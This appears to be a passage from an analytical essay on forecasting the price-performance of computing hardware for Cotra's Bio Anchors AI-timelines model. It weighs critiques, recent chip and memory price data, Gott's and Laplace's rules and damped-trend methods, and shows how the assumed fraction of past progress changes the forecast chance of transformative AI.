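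Matthew Barnett, who wrote the comment, thought the long life of the older trend was weak evidence and the A100 weaker still. He expected price-performance to keep doubling every 3 to 4 years, or to slow further as chips approached physical limits. It seemed hard to imagine that engineers who had just lived through a slowdown would suddenly find a much faster path. He gave a 20% chance that progress would robustly speed up within twenty years and then hold that pace for thirty more, and so an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. (He also objected that she had used single numbers where she should have used ranges.)

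Some of Barnett's evidence was shaky. He cited the Median Group for a doubling time of about 3.5 years over the previous decade. In its survey of earlier work, Epoch AI lists 1.5 years for the same group's 2018 study, and reports that the group corrected problems Epoch AI had found in its estimates. Barnett also pointed to a slowdown in the world's fastest supercomputers.

In the main counter-reply, a comment under his post, a reader argued that the price that matters for AI is that of computation in large training runs. This could fall faster than the price of computation in general, thanks to specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic. The reader doubted that specialisation could support a faster trend permanently, but thought it might for ten years or so. Heim, who also replied, was fairly optimistic too. He noted that charts of peak speed miss improvements in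 the connections between chips, and that a group training a large language model had reported those connections as its bottleneck.

Later evidence supports each side on a different kind of hardware. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.46 years appears to support Cotra's 2.5. But Coyle and Hampton took the same 470 GPUs, allowed the trend's slope to change in 2015, and found a doubling time of 2.1 years before that date and 3.7 years after it. Barnett's range of 3 to 4 years fits the later period well, although the confidence interval there runs from 2.7 to 6 years. His range was too optimistic for CPUs, whose price-performance would take more than twenty years to double at the average rate after 2015.

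For the chips that AI developers buy, however, the slow trend did not continue. Between 2023 and 2025, their performance per dollar doubled about every 1.7 years, even after correcting for lower precision. The counter-reply has therefore been right so far, but much of its argument concerns specialisation, which gives only a one-time gain. Three years of fast progress can refute a prediction that progress was about to slow, but they are weak evidence about whether a 2.5-year doubling time will last until the 2070s.

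On the forum, romeo attributes the recent growth in computation per unit of chip area, about 1.35-fold a year at fixed precision, to denser transistors (a factor of 1.25) and better design (a factor of 1.1). He expects this growth to slow to an average of 1.25-fold a year through 2045, again assuming no human-level AI. Cheaper manufacturing and lower margins would contribute another factor of 1.1, so price-performance would grow about 1.4-fold a year and double every 2.1 years. This is faster than Cotra assumed, and much faster than Barnett did.

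### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Some readers of the record think that all of these doubling times are too long. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 LessWrong post, starts from a chart that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized, which runs from the mechanical calculators of 1900 through the twentieth century. The points bend upwards on its logarithmic axis, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The writer added a $270 AMD graphics card from 2023, judged that it lay on the curve, and calculated a current doubling time of 0.93 years.

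According to the post, published estimates show slower progress because each kind of hardware follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. An analyst who studies only GPUs will measure one such curve and miss the jump to whatever replaces them. If the long curve continued, a dollar would buy roughly 1,000 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2023, compared with about ten times on an ordinary exponential trend.

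A factor of 1,000 is high even by the post's own figures. Seven years at a constant doubling time of 0.93 years give a factor of about 180, and reaching 1,000 requires an average doubling time of 0.7 years. When a commenter asked how the curve could produce such a number, the writer replied that it came from looking at the plot, and refused to go below two orders of magnitude. Another commenter, a former chip designer, used figures from Wikipedia and found that progress had slowed, with successive hundredfold gains taking six years, then nine, then eleven.

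Nordhaus's data show almost no progress before 1945 and rapid progress after it, which helps explain the upward bend, since a smooth accelerating curve drawn through both periods will bend upwards. Within the period since 1945, the rate of progress fell for three decades, more than tripled after 1985 and then fell again. Neither CPUs nor GPUs fit a pattern of acceleration in the fifteen years after 2006, although someone writing in 2006 could reasonably have seen one, since the cost of computation had fallen by 37% a year before 1980 and 64% a year after it.

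Data from Epoch AI now also allow a direct test. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, the performance that an average dollar bought in AI chips rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a factor of 2.5. This matches a steady path to a tenfold gain by 2030. A doubling time of 0.93 years would have given a factor of nearly 8 over those 2.75 years.

The faster curve tracks the best available hardware, so an advocate could object to testing it against the average dollar. Google's TPU v6e offers about seven times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2023 price, but a good part of that difference is NVIDIA's profit, because Epoch AI prices the H100 at what customers paid NVIDIA and the TPU at what Google paid its manufacturing partners. Among NVIDIA's own chips, the GB300 of 2025 offers 2.9 times the performance per dollar of the H100 in 2023.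 A new kind of hardware could still return the trend to Kurzweil's curve by 2030, but it would now have to deliver a gain of about 400-fold in roughly four years.

### Chips, rents and memory in 2025 and 2026

For AI chips, the best current estimate is still Epoch AI's 49% growth a year. Most of these chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported deals and executives' statements, then weights each chip by the money spent on it. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

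Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100. A trend line across both periods therefore depends heavily on its start and end dates. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of 40% a year, a doubling every 2.1 years.

Epoch AI's dashboard still gave the rate as 49% in November 2026, but that figure is based on purchases that end in 2025. Several of the prices that make up the cost of computing have risen since then.

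Rents have moved the most. Introl, a company that installs data centre hardware, reports in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* that the rent for an H100 had fallen 64% by December 2025. It also calculated that owners could not recover the price of the chip at $1.65 an hour, so the fall could not have gone on much longer. In 2026 rents began rising. *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes surge pricing. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company raised its hourly rates for four NVIDIA chips by 17% to 21% from October.

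DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) reports that NVIDIA told investors in November that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for the H100's generation at twice the original price, and that rents for its B300 had risen more than 60% since launch. The article is an automatically generated news brief, so the exact figures need some caution, but the other reports also show prices rising. When the rent on an unchanged chip doubles, the renter loses one doubling of price-performance, or about 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate.

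There is also no single rental price to use in a series. In mid-October 2026, an index of transaction prices stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That difference is equivalent to about eight months of progress.

Rental prices matter here because Cotra based her starting value on the cost of renting a V100 in 2020, about $1 an hour. The H100 is roughly ten times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic and rents for $2.74 an hour, so it provides about 3.6 times as much peak performance per dollar. Comparing two ageing chips is crude, but it suggests that rental price-performance has doubled only about every three years since her report, much more slowly than purchase prices suggest.

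Memory has also become more expensive, which is a sharper break with the past because falling memory prices were long part of the general trend. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐* (2026) reports a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that contract prices for DRAM, the working memory in computers, would rise 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast of another 10–15% for DRAM and 15–20% for the flash memory used in storage. Together, the two DRAM forecasts imply a rise of 24–36% in half a year. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast that prices will keep rising in 2027, but by no more than 5% a quarter by the end of the year.

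TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory makes up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. Epoch AI's series covers the price of the accelerator module but not the rest of the server, so it will miss much of this increase, though not the part that comes from the stacks of fast memory on the AI chips themselves. TrendForce expects the newest kind of this memory to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, 288 gigabytes, about what a top accelerator now carries, would cost between $6,900 and $12,700, up to half of what buyers paid for an entire H100 in 2025.

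There is less evidence that the prices of chips themselves have risen. The H100 became cheaper between 2023 and 2025. According to the DoNews brief, Gigabyte and Asus, which build consumer graphics cards, raised the cost price of models including the RTX 5080 from November 2026, but there is no comparable price series yet for data centre chips in 2026.

A 60% rise in rents is 0.2 of an order of magnitude, which is small compared with the ten or more gained since 1960. It can still badly mislead a forecaster who estimates the current rate from two or three years of prices. At 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, a shortage that raises rents this much hides more than a year of technical progress, and its end will look like a sudden acceleration.

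## Why one half? Arguments for and against a fraction

Once a forecaster has settled how many orders of magnitude computing gained in the past, there is still the question of why half of them should recur. Cotra called her figure a guess. A proper case for it would need three premises:

- Computing's own past is the right guide to its future.
- The future will bring more of the same progress, but less of it.
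- The right discount is about one half.

A reader can accept the first two and still have no reason to prefer a half to a quarter or three quarters.

### Which past is the guide?

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and these can give different forecasts. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman gives the example of a film director who has made several films. The reference class could be his own films or other films of the same genre, and Kahneman thinks there is no single answer. He suggests looking at the statistics for several classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more.

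Projections of computing progress depend on which period of its history they extrapolate. Over eighty years, the average pace since the 1940s would bring about 16 orders of magnitude, while the slower recent pace that AI Impacts found would bring 5 to 8. Cotra's figure of six falls within the slower range. A forecaster who extrapolates the slower pace therefore gets roughly half of past progress without applying any discount, and halving that result may count the same slowdown twice.

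A wider class would include other steadily improving technologies. Computing is an outlier among them. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) cites Gordon Moore's 2003 observation that the semiconductor industry was still growing far faster than almost any other. A technology that improves by 10% a year gains only 3.3 orders of magnitude in eighty years. Statisticians expect outliers to be followed by results closer to the average, which is a reason to forecast less progress than computing's own record implies. But that expectation is strongest when luck produced the extreme result, and a pace that lasted for decades was probably not luck.

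Some technologies level off, as processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes each second, did. Zhang attributes the doubling of performance with each chip generation before 2000 to a 40% rise in clock speed and a 41% gain from better design. Performance rose 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings, in the twenty years before 2005, so on that split, clock speed rose about 29-fold. Someone who predicted in 2005 that half of those orders of magnitude would recur would have expected a further fivefold rise. But the scaling rule that had let designers raise the clock speed with every generation failed, and clock speeds barely rose over the next fifteen years.

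But clock speed is only one factor in price-performance. When it stalled, designers put more cores on each chip, and AI developers moved to GPUs. This is a good reason to project from computing's overall record rather than from any single component's, because the overall record already includes several technologies that levelled off and were replaced. It is still uncertain whether another replacement will turn up.

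### Is this an outside view at all?

Counting orders of magnitude is appealing partly because it seems to be an outside view, a kind of forecasting with a good reputation. Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. He lists what he has heard AI forecasters call an outside view, including reference class forecasting, trend extrapolation, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He also lists what they call an inside view. Cotra's model is on both lists, and so is trend extrapolation, which is on the second list when it comes with an argument for using that particular trend.

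Kokotajlo guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involve a reference class. He worries that people give the other methods credibility that reference class forecasting earned. He doesn't object to extrapolating trends, and only asks people to name the method they are using. In his terms, "half of past progress" is a trend extrapolation followed by a wild guess, or by an intuition if the forecaster would give the same number tomorrow.

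One could fairly reply that most of the methods on his first list are kinds of statistical reasoning and share some of its strengths. But reference class forecasting is strong because it uses the frequency of outcomes in many finished cases, and the history of computing is a single unfinished case.

The best argument for the method is that the historical record is the only measurement of how much unforeseen inventions have added so far, and a forecaster who leaves them out is in effect predicting that there will be none. Using a fraction also puts the forecaster's judgment into one visible number that a critic can replace. Astral Codex Ten judged Cotra "pretty close" so far on FLOP per dollar, though far too low on algorithmic progress, which ran at about 200% a year compared with her 30%. The FLOP per dollar result is evidence for her growth rate but not for the fraction, because the fraction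 sets a ceiling that her forecast doesn't reach for about fifty years.

### More of the same, but less

The usual reason to expect less progress in the future than in the past is diminishing returns to research, and growth in the price-performance of ordinary processors has clearly slowed since 2005. The longer record gives weaker support for expecting less. By Nordhaus's figures, computing gained about 5.4 orders of magnitude between 1945 and 1975, with the pace falling every decade, and then about 7 between 1975 and 2006. A forecaster in 1975 would have had good reason to wrongly predict smaller gains over the next three decades.

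"Less" is also ambiguous, because progress can slow every year and still add up to more over a longer period. Zhang's own proposal shows this. He fits the logarithm of transistor density, and of chip performance, to a curve proportional to t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. The curve bends downwards but has no ceiling. If price-performance followed it, the average yearly gain between 2020 and 2100 would be 15% lower than between 1960 and 2020. The total gain would nonetheless be 14% higher, because the future period is twenty years longer. That is a slowdown with a fraction of 1.14. (Zhang bets on the curve for only another twenty years, and does so "cautiously".)

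Some people reject the premise of a discount altogether. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* declines to bet against an accelerating curve that had held for 123 years. But *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) cites a book by Stephen Schnaars that reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. Most were too high, and those that assumed accelerating growth had the largest errors. These forecasts were largely about what people would buy, not what engineers would achieve, so they give only general support for a discount.

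### A random point in the history of progress

One argument does yield probabilities. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. He started from the Copernican principle that observers should not assume they live at a special time unless they have evidence that they do. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) connects this approach with the tendency of things that have lasted longer to go on lasting longer, and notes that similar reasoning can apply to quantities other than time.

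To apply it to computing, let u be the share of all the orders of magnitude computing will ever gain that it has gained already. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that total, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The ratio of future to past progress is (1 − u)/u. This is greater than a fraction f whenever u is less than 1/(1 + f), so

**P(future progress > f × past progress) = 1/(1 + f).**

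With a past gain of twelve orders of magnitude, the rule gives these chances:

| Fraction f | Further orders of magnitude | Chance of exceeding them |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 6 | 67% |
| 1 | 12 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 33% |

On this argument, half is a cautious figure, because the median is another twelve orders of magnitude and the chance of exceeding six is two-thirds. But the rule covers all future progress, whereas Cotra's total is for 2100, so the chance of exceeding six by then must be lower.

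The rule also allows absurdly large gains. Gott usually quotes a 95% interval, which runs from 1/39 of the past to 39 times the past. For computing, that is 0.3 to 468 further orders of magnitude. The upper end is physically implausible, which suggests that the rule leaves out something we know.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, explains that learning something's age changes the odds that it is in the first half of its life. If you pick a dog without knowing its age, those odds are even. Once you learn that it is twelve, they depend on how long dogs live. Caves found six dogs over the age of ten among his department's pets and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age. He gave Gott odds of two to one, although Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long. Gott answered, "I don't do bets." All six dogs had died by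 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

Gott also gives a Bayesian derivation, which starts by treating every order of magnitude of total lifespan as equally likely. It then shifts weight towards short lifespans, because an observation at a random time is more likely to find a given age in a short life than in a long one. Caves objects that long-lived things are also more likely to be in progress when somebody looks. The two effects cancel, so learning the age only rules out lifespans shorter than that age. Ord is more sympathetic to the derivation, but he also stresses that it depends on knowing nothing else about the thing. Both therefore confine the rule to cases where the forecaster has no idea of the natural scale.

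Gott's predictions have done well as a group. By 2016, 42 of the 44 Broadway plays running when his paper appeared had closed, all within his 95% intervals. Ord shows why this is weaker evidence than it looks. If you guess at every moment of every life that the future will be as long as the past, half your guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the true lifespans are, but individual guesses can still be very bad.

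Computing has an identifiable scale. Erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit. According to Zhang, the old trend in energy efficiency would have reached this limit by around 2050. Designers might find ways around it, but it still makes computing more like the dogs than like something of unknown lifespan. The chances in the table are therefore probably too high, especially in the lower rows.

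### Years or orders of magnitude?

The calculation above placed the present at random among orders of magnitude. But the Copernican principle concerns when an observer happens to look, and observers are spread over years. If progress is steady, sampling by year gives the same result as sampling by order of magnitude. Suppose instead that computing gains twelve orders of magnitude in sixty years and another twelve over the following 240. A random order of magnitude has an even chance of falling in the first half of that progress, but a random year has only a one-in-five chance. When progress slows, more of the years fall in the later part of the progress, so sampling by year predicts smaller remaining gains.

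Counting in years also requires assuming a future pace to convert the remaining years into progress. For two starting dates, the next table gives the chance that progress lasts long enough to add six orders of magnitude after 2020.

| Assumed pace, orders of magnitude a year | Years needed | Chance if computing began in 1945 | Chance if it began in 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (twelve in 75 years) | 38 | 67% | 82% |
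| 0.12 (Cotra's rate) | 50 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.075 (six spread over 80 years) | 80 | 48% | 68% |

The starting date matters a good deal here, and it depends on whether adding machines count as computing, which is a matter of taste. The date hardly matters when counting orders of magnitude, because so few of them came before 1945.

The choice of scale can matter far more than this. If the random point were uniform in price-performance itself rather than in its logarithm, the chance of a further millionfold gain would be one in a million. The Copernican principle does not rule out that version for quantities other than time. Ord gives the sales of a record album as a quantity for which the reasoning does work, since a buyer can reasonably treat their own purchase as a random one among all the album's sales, past and future. It is hard to think of anything that picks an order of magnitude at random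 in the same way.

A better reason for counting in orders of magnitude comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who did not assume a random observer. He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, putting each one back. If every mixture is equally likely beforehand and the first n draws are white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). Suppose each tenfold gain is a draw, and black means that progress ends. After twelve successes, the chance of failing at the next is 1 in 14. The chance of six more successes is 13/19, or 68%, and the chance of twelve more is 13/25, or 52%, both close to Gott's figures.

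The urn assumes that each tenfold gain is as likely to succeed as the one before, and diminishing returns make that doubtful. Ord works out what happens when the risk of ending rises over time as some power b, and the forecaster doesn't know its overall size. Carried over from years to orders of magnitude, his result for a long record is

P(future progress > f × past progress) ≈ (1 + f)^−(1+b).

| How the risk of ending changes as progress accumulates | Chance of exceeding half | Median fraction |
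|---|---|---|
| Constant (b = 0) | 67% | 1 |
| Rises as the square root (b = 0.5) | 54% | 0.59 |
| Rises as the power 0.71 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Rises in proportion (b = 1) | 44% | 0.41 |

So a fraction of one half can be the median forecast if tenfold gains get riskier at roughly this pace. That assumption is plausible, but nobody has measured b. If the risk rises exponentially, a long past no longer implies a long future. Ord also describes a mechanism, due to Nassim Taleb, that supports a larger fraction. If a thing's robustness follows a random walk until it hits zero, its median future is three times its past.

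### Damped trends

Forecasters of sales and inventories have a more practical way to project "the same but less". In a damped trend, each period's gain is a fixed proportion φ of the one before. If computing gained s orders of magnitude in the latest year, it gains sφ in the next, sφ² in the year after, and so on. The sum over n years is

sφ(1 − φⁿ)/(1 − φ),

which approaches **sφ/(1 − φ)** as n grows. With s = 0.2 and an eventual total of six, φ/(1 − φ) must equal 30, so φ is 30/31, or about 0.968. The yearly gain shrinks by about 3.2% a year. Half of the total arrives within 21 years and about 93% within eighty.

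Gardner interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average number of periods that a trend runs before it changes. On that reading, computing would gain six orders of magnitude if the pace of 0.2 a year lasted another thirty years on average and then stopped. A forecaster may find thirty years easier to judge than a fraction of one half.

The total is very sensitive to φ, as the next table shows for a starting pace of 0.2 a year.

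| φ | Eventual gain, orders of magnitude | Gain within 80 years | Eventual gain as a share of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| 0.968 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 10.9 | 1.65 |

A forecaster would need to know φ to within about a hundredth to tell a third from a half, and computing's record is too erratic for that precision. The formula also uses only the current pace and the damping, not the past total, so two technologies with the same recent pace get the same forecast even if one has gained twelve orders of magnitude and the other two. With φ at 0.968 and a starting pace of 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, the rate for GPUs after 2015, the eventual gain is only 2.4 orders of magnitude. A damped trend therefore supports discounting future progress, but not setting it at a fraction of past progress.

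### How well damping works

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, introduced the method's standard form and tested it on 1,001 series, mostly of sales, economic figures and population. They held back the last 6 observations of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and forecast them from the rest. The average error was 16.2% with damping allowed and 18.1% with a straight line. The errors were 8.3% and 8.7% at one step ahead, and 21.7% and 24.8% at eighteen steps.

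Most later tests also support damping. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, reviewed eight papers and found that damping reduced error by 12% on average, with a gain in all but one. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, let a program choose the damping for 3,003 series. The program damped between 70% and 84% of them, depending on the method used to set the starting values.

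The details of these tests are less favourable to a discount for computing. In a subset of the 1985 data, most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy was about the same as with a straight line. Forecasts from a rival system that damped every series fell well below the data whenever the trend was strong. Gardner says that φ comes out near 1 when a series has a strong trend and little noise. Price-performance has one of the strongest trends on record, though not a smooth one, so an automatic procedure might well choose no discount.

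Armstrong and colleagues go further and name Moore's law as a trend that forecasters should not damp, because it had held for half a century and they saw reason to expect its causes to persist. They described it as a doubling of computer performance every two years, but ordinary processors had already stopped improving that fast. Their advice has held up better for the chips that AI developers buy.

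The larger problem is that the longest yearly forecasts in these tests ran only six years. Damping at 0.968 lowers a projection by only 0.13 orders of magnitude over six years, but by more than ten orders of magnitude over eighty. Testing the six-year difference therefore provides very little evidence about the eighty-year one. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie themselves doubted whether any such method was of practical use beyond about twelve steps ahead.

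When the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record, Armstrong and colleagues recommend damping the trend towards zero or averaging it with the trends of similar cases. This rule would apply to anyone projecting eighty years ahead from sixty years of data. Their evidence for it is one study of forecasts of new drugs' first-year sales from thirteen weeks of data, which tested averaging across similar products but not damping. Gardner thinks the rule is too cautious, because he often forecasts airline customers' use of frequent flyer miles further ahead than his relevant data go back, with good reason to expect growth throughout.

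One half appears in this literature by coincidence, in the Theta method, which did very well in a forecasting competition using the same 3,003 series. *Unmasking the Theta method* (Hyndman and Billah, 2001) showed that this seemingly complicated method amounts to a standard smoothing method plus a constant drift. Gardner notes that the drift is half the slope of a straight line through the data. Halving computing's slope of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would give eight orders of magnitude over eighty years, two-thirds of the past total. But the method did much worse on telecommunications data, so even for short forecasts there is no general reason to prefer one half.

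### From a discount to a number

Perhaps the simplest argument for one half is that it is the midpoint. If the remaining gain is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and another twelve orders of magnitude, the median is six, and a forecast of six can't be off by more than six. This is a sensible way to choose for someone with no further information.

But the upper limit is arbitrary. If the old pace of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year could continue until 2100, the limit would be sixteen and the midpoint eight. If all factors between one and a trillion were equally likely, instead of all orders of magnitude, the median would be half a trillion, or 11.7 orders of magnitude. The midpoint is six only because the forecaster has chosen a logarithmic scale and assumed that future gains won't exceed past ones.

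The arguments justify some discount on the long-run pace, because processors have slowed, physics imposes at least some limits, and long-range forecasts of growth tend to be too high. But they don't determine how large the discount should be. A forecaster could support a third or three quarters with assumptions about as reasonable as those behind a half, and the available evidence can't rule out any of the three.

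## How the choice of fraction changes the result

Even if the evidence can't distinguish between a third and three quarters, the two fractions may give the same forecast for the next few decades. Whether they do depends on how fast progress runs before it reaches its total, which the forecaster has to decide separately.

### Four fractions at one pace

Suppose that computing gained twelve orders of magnitude in the past, and that price-performance doubles every 2.5 years from 2025, as Cotra assumed, until it hits a hard ceiling. Until then, it gains one order of magnitude every 8.3 years, and the fraction determines only the year growth stops.

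| Fraction | Total further gain, orders of magnitude | Year growth stops | Gain by 2050 | Gain by 2075 | Gain by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 2050 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 2075 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 9 | 2100 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 2125 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The four forecasts are identical until 2050, so no price of computing observed before then could settle a disagreement over the fraction. After 2050, the forecast based on a quarter of past progress falls behind the others. Choosing a half instead of a quarter makes the predicted price 1,000 times lower, but only from 2075 onwards. In a forecast that ends in 2100, as Cotra's does, expecting three quarters of past progress to recur gives the same result as expecting all of it.

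### Levelling off gradually

The forecasts agree for so long because in each one growth continues at full speed and then stops abruptly. If growth slowed gradually instead, the forecasts might diverge sooner, depending on whether price-performance itself or its logarithm is what levels off smoothly.

Cotra's logistic curve bends price-performance itself, so it stays close to the straight line until the last few doublings. In a 2023 model of when transformative AI will arrive, Epoch AI used another curve of this kind to keep spending and algorithmic efficiency below their limits:

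κ(v, l) = l × (1 − e^(−v/l)).

Here v is the value that unlimited growth would give, and l is the limit. If price-performance followed this curve, it would be at 63% of the limit in the year when the straight line reached the limit. The shortfall would be only 0.2 orders of magnitude, and in 2050 it would be visible only in the forecast based on a fraction of one quarter.

Applying the same formula to the number of orders of magnitude gives a very different forecast. If r is the initial yearly gain and G the eventual total, both in orders of magnitude, then the gain after t years is

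**G × (1 − e^(−rt/G)).**

This is the damped trend in continuous form. Progress starts to slow immediately, and it slows faster when the total is smaller. With r at 0.12, the forecast using a fraction of one quarter is 30% below the forecast using a fraction of one by 2035, and by 2050 the higher forecast is nearly six times the lower. With a fraction of one half, the doubling time lengthens from 2.5 years in 2025 to 4.1 years in 2050.

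A damped curve also approaches its total very slowly, so forecasting half of past progress by 2100 is different from forecasting half of past progress in total. If the eventual gain is six orders of magnitude, which is half of past progress, only 4.7 arrive by 2100. To reach six by 2100, the curve needs an eventual total of about 10.2, or 85% of past progress.

The damped curve looks somewhat more realistic for a single kind of hardware, since CPU progress faded over about two decades instead of stopping at once. Total FLOP per dollar would also keep rising for a while after chips stopped improving, because owners would keep them for longer. Epoch AI's model sets a chip's working life in years at 1.2/(g + 0.1), where g is the yearly growth in chip speed. This gives three years when chips improve by 30% a year and twelve when they don't improve. The fourfold increase in working life would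 add 0.6 orders of magnitude to total FLOP per dollar as speed per dollar levelled off.

### The same total at a slower pace

A forecaster can also spread the total evenly over the whole period. Six orders of magnitude over eighty years is 0.075 orders of magnitude a year, which means price-performance doubles every 4 years. At that pace it rises about 75-fold by 2050, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 2.5 years. Both forecasts assume that half of past progress will recur, but the slower one gives about 14 times less computation per dollar in 2050. A computation that costs $1 billion in 2025 would cost about $1 million in 2050 at the faster pace and $13 million at the slower one.

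The next table compares the three paths. All figures are orders of magnitude gained since 2025.

| Fraction | 2050, hard ceiling | 2050, damped | 2050, spread evenly | 2100, hard ceiling | 2100, damped | 2100, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1/2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 3/4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 11.3 |

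If progress is spread evenly, the fraction matters from the first year because it sets the pace as well as the total. By 2050, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 650. A smaller fraction can still mean cheaper computing if progress comes sooner. Computing is cheaper until 2065 in a forecast of a quarter of past progress at the fast pace than in a forecast of half of past progress spread evenly. Anyone planning for the 2040s learns very little from the fraction unless the forecaster also gives a doubling time.

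### What the total does to the probability of transformative AI

These differences matter to Bio Anchors only to the extent that they change its probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist tested the effect by reducing the total hardware gain in Cotra's spreadsheet. Each run started with the 144-fold gain from Cotra's list of foreseeable improvements and multiplied it by a further gain from inventions not yet made.

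| Hardware gain after 2020 | Orders of magnitude | Chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% |
| 144 × 6 | 2.9 | 52% |
| 144 × 600 | 4.9 | 66% |
| 144 × 60,000 (Cotra's forecast) | 6.9 | 78% |

Each order of magnitude adds six or seven percentage points. This is about what one would expect, since Cotra's distribution of training requirements spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, with an average of just under 5% in each. The 34% assumes that computers never improve, and the 52% assumes an 864-fold gain. In a 2022 essay on the record of futurists, the software critic Dan Luu at first paired the 34% with a 144-fold gain. A factor of six then seemed to add 18 points, and he called the model's behaviour senseless.

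Interpolating in the table isolates the effect of the fraction. Counted from 2020, a quarter of twelve orders of magnitude gives a chance of about 52% by 2100, and a half gives about 72%. If the chance kept rising at the same rate, three quarters would give about 90%, but the gains must shrink as the total approaches 97%, the most that Cotra's model allows by 2100. Cotra guessed the fraction, so the difference of 20 percentage points between a quarter and a half is large.

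### Cotra's range and other people's inputs

Cotra published conservative and aggressive views alongside her best guess. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique of her Open Philanthropy colleague's forecasts, collects them.

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
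| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

These are views that Cotra thought someone could reasonably defend. A commenter on the critique rightly warned against treating them as a confidence interval. They also vary assumptions other than hardware. For example, her conservative forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2025 was $300 million instead of $1 billion. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* observes that in the conservative case, developers don't come close to affording the evolution anchor by 2100.

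Scott Alexander tried his own inputs in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He lengthened the price halving time from 2.5 to 3.5 years, cut maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, and lowered GDP growth from 3% to 2%. He also changed the weights on the anchors and assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the computation required halving every 1.5 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes offset each other, so the small shift doesn't show that the price halving time is unimportant.

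A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The organisers asked about future computing prices, spending on AI and algorithmic efficiency, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. Hadshar converted the answers into inputs for Cotra's model.

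| | Cotra | XPT median | XPT most aggressive | XPT most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price halving time, years | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest training run, years | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Halving time of the computation required, years | 2–3.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Chance by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
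| Median year | 2050 | 2090 | 2065 | After 2100 |

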